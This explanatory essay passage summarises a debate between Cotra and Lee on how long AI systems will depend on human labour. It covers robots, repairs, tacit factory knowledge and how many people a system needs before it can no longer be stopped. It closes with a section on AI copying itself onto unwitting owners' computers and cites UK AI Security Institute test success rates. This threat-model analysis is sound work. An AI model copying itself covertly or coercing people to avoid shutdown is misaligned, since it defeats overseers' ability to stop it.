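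Much of the disagreement is about robots. Companies already produce humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects the problem is mostly their software, in which case better AI could make existing bodies useful quite quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, which have to pick things up without crushing them.

Lee also stresses upkeep. A robot isn't worth having if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. His example is Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. Six years before the interview, they seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still haven't done so, and Lee suspects that reliability and the labour needed for repairs are part of the reason.

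Some of the knowledge involved has never been written down. Lee thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone who worked in them vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, because thousands of those workers know things like which setting keeps a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such work because automating it is profitable, and that AI will also get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing the workers would make the factories dramatically faster. If he is right, companies would have less incentive to automate the work.

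Lee's cases are good evidence that machines spread slowly under ordinary commercial conditions. They are weaker evidence about Cotra's forecast, which assumes that AI will become much more intelligent and help remove the obstacles. She also allows for a route that doesn't need humanoid robots, in which very capable AI directs laboratory work that leads to tiny self-replicating machines. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades to develop.

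People's ability to stop an AI may depend more on how many people it still needs than on when it will need none. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain, from mines to power stations, and track how that number falls. Once it reaches thousands or hundreds, an AI could keep running with the help of a small group, willing or coerced, even if everyone else refused.

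Cotra and Lee disagree on how few people could be needed before robots can do everything. Cotra imagines millions of robots with a few thousand people filling in the gaps. Lee expects the gaps to be in too many places for so few people to cover. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile, and the same is true of every telephone pole and crawl space.

Even Cotra calls AI self-sufficiency a pretty late milestone, but a company can come to depend on its maintenance agent much sooner. So for years at least, AI systems will probably still need people, while many organisations will find it hard to operate without AI.

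### Copies on other people's machines

An AI could escape some kinds of neglect long before it was self-sufficient, by copying itself to computers whose owners don't know it is there. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on the skills this would require. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows success rates rising from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The Institute ran these tests in simplified, controlled conditions and considered an attempt unlikely to succeed in the real world. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the rates are probably out of date, but the caveat about test conditions still applies.

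A copy on somebody else's computer would still need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which the owner would keep providing without knowing there was anything to switch off.
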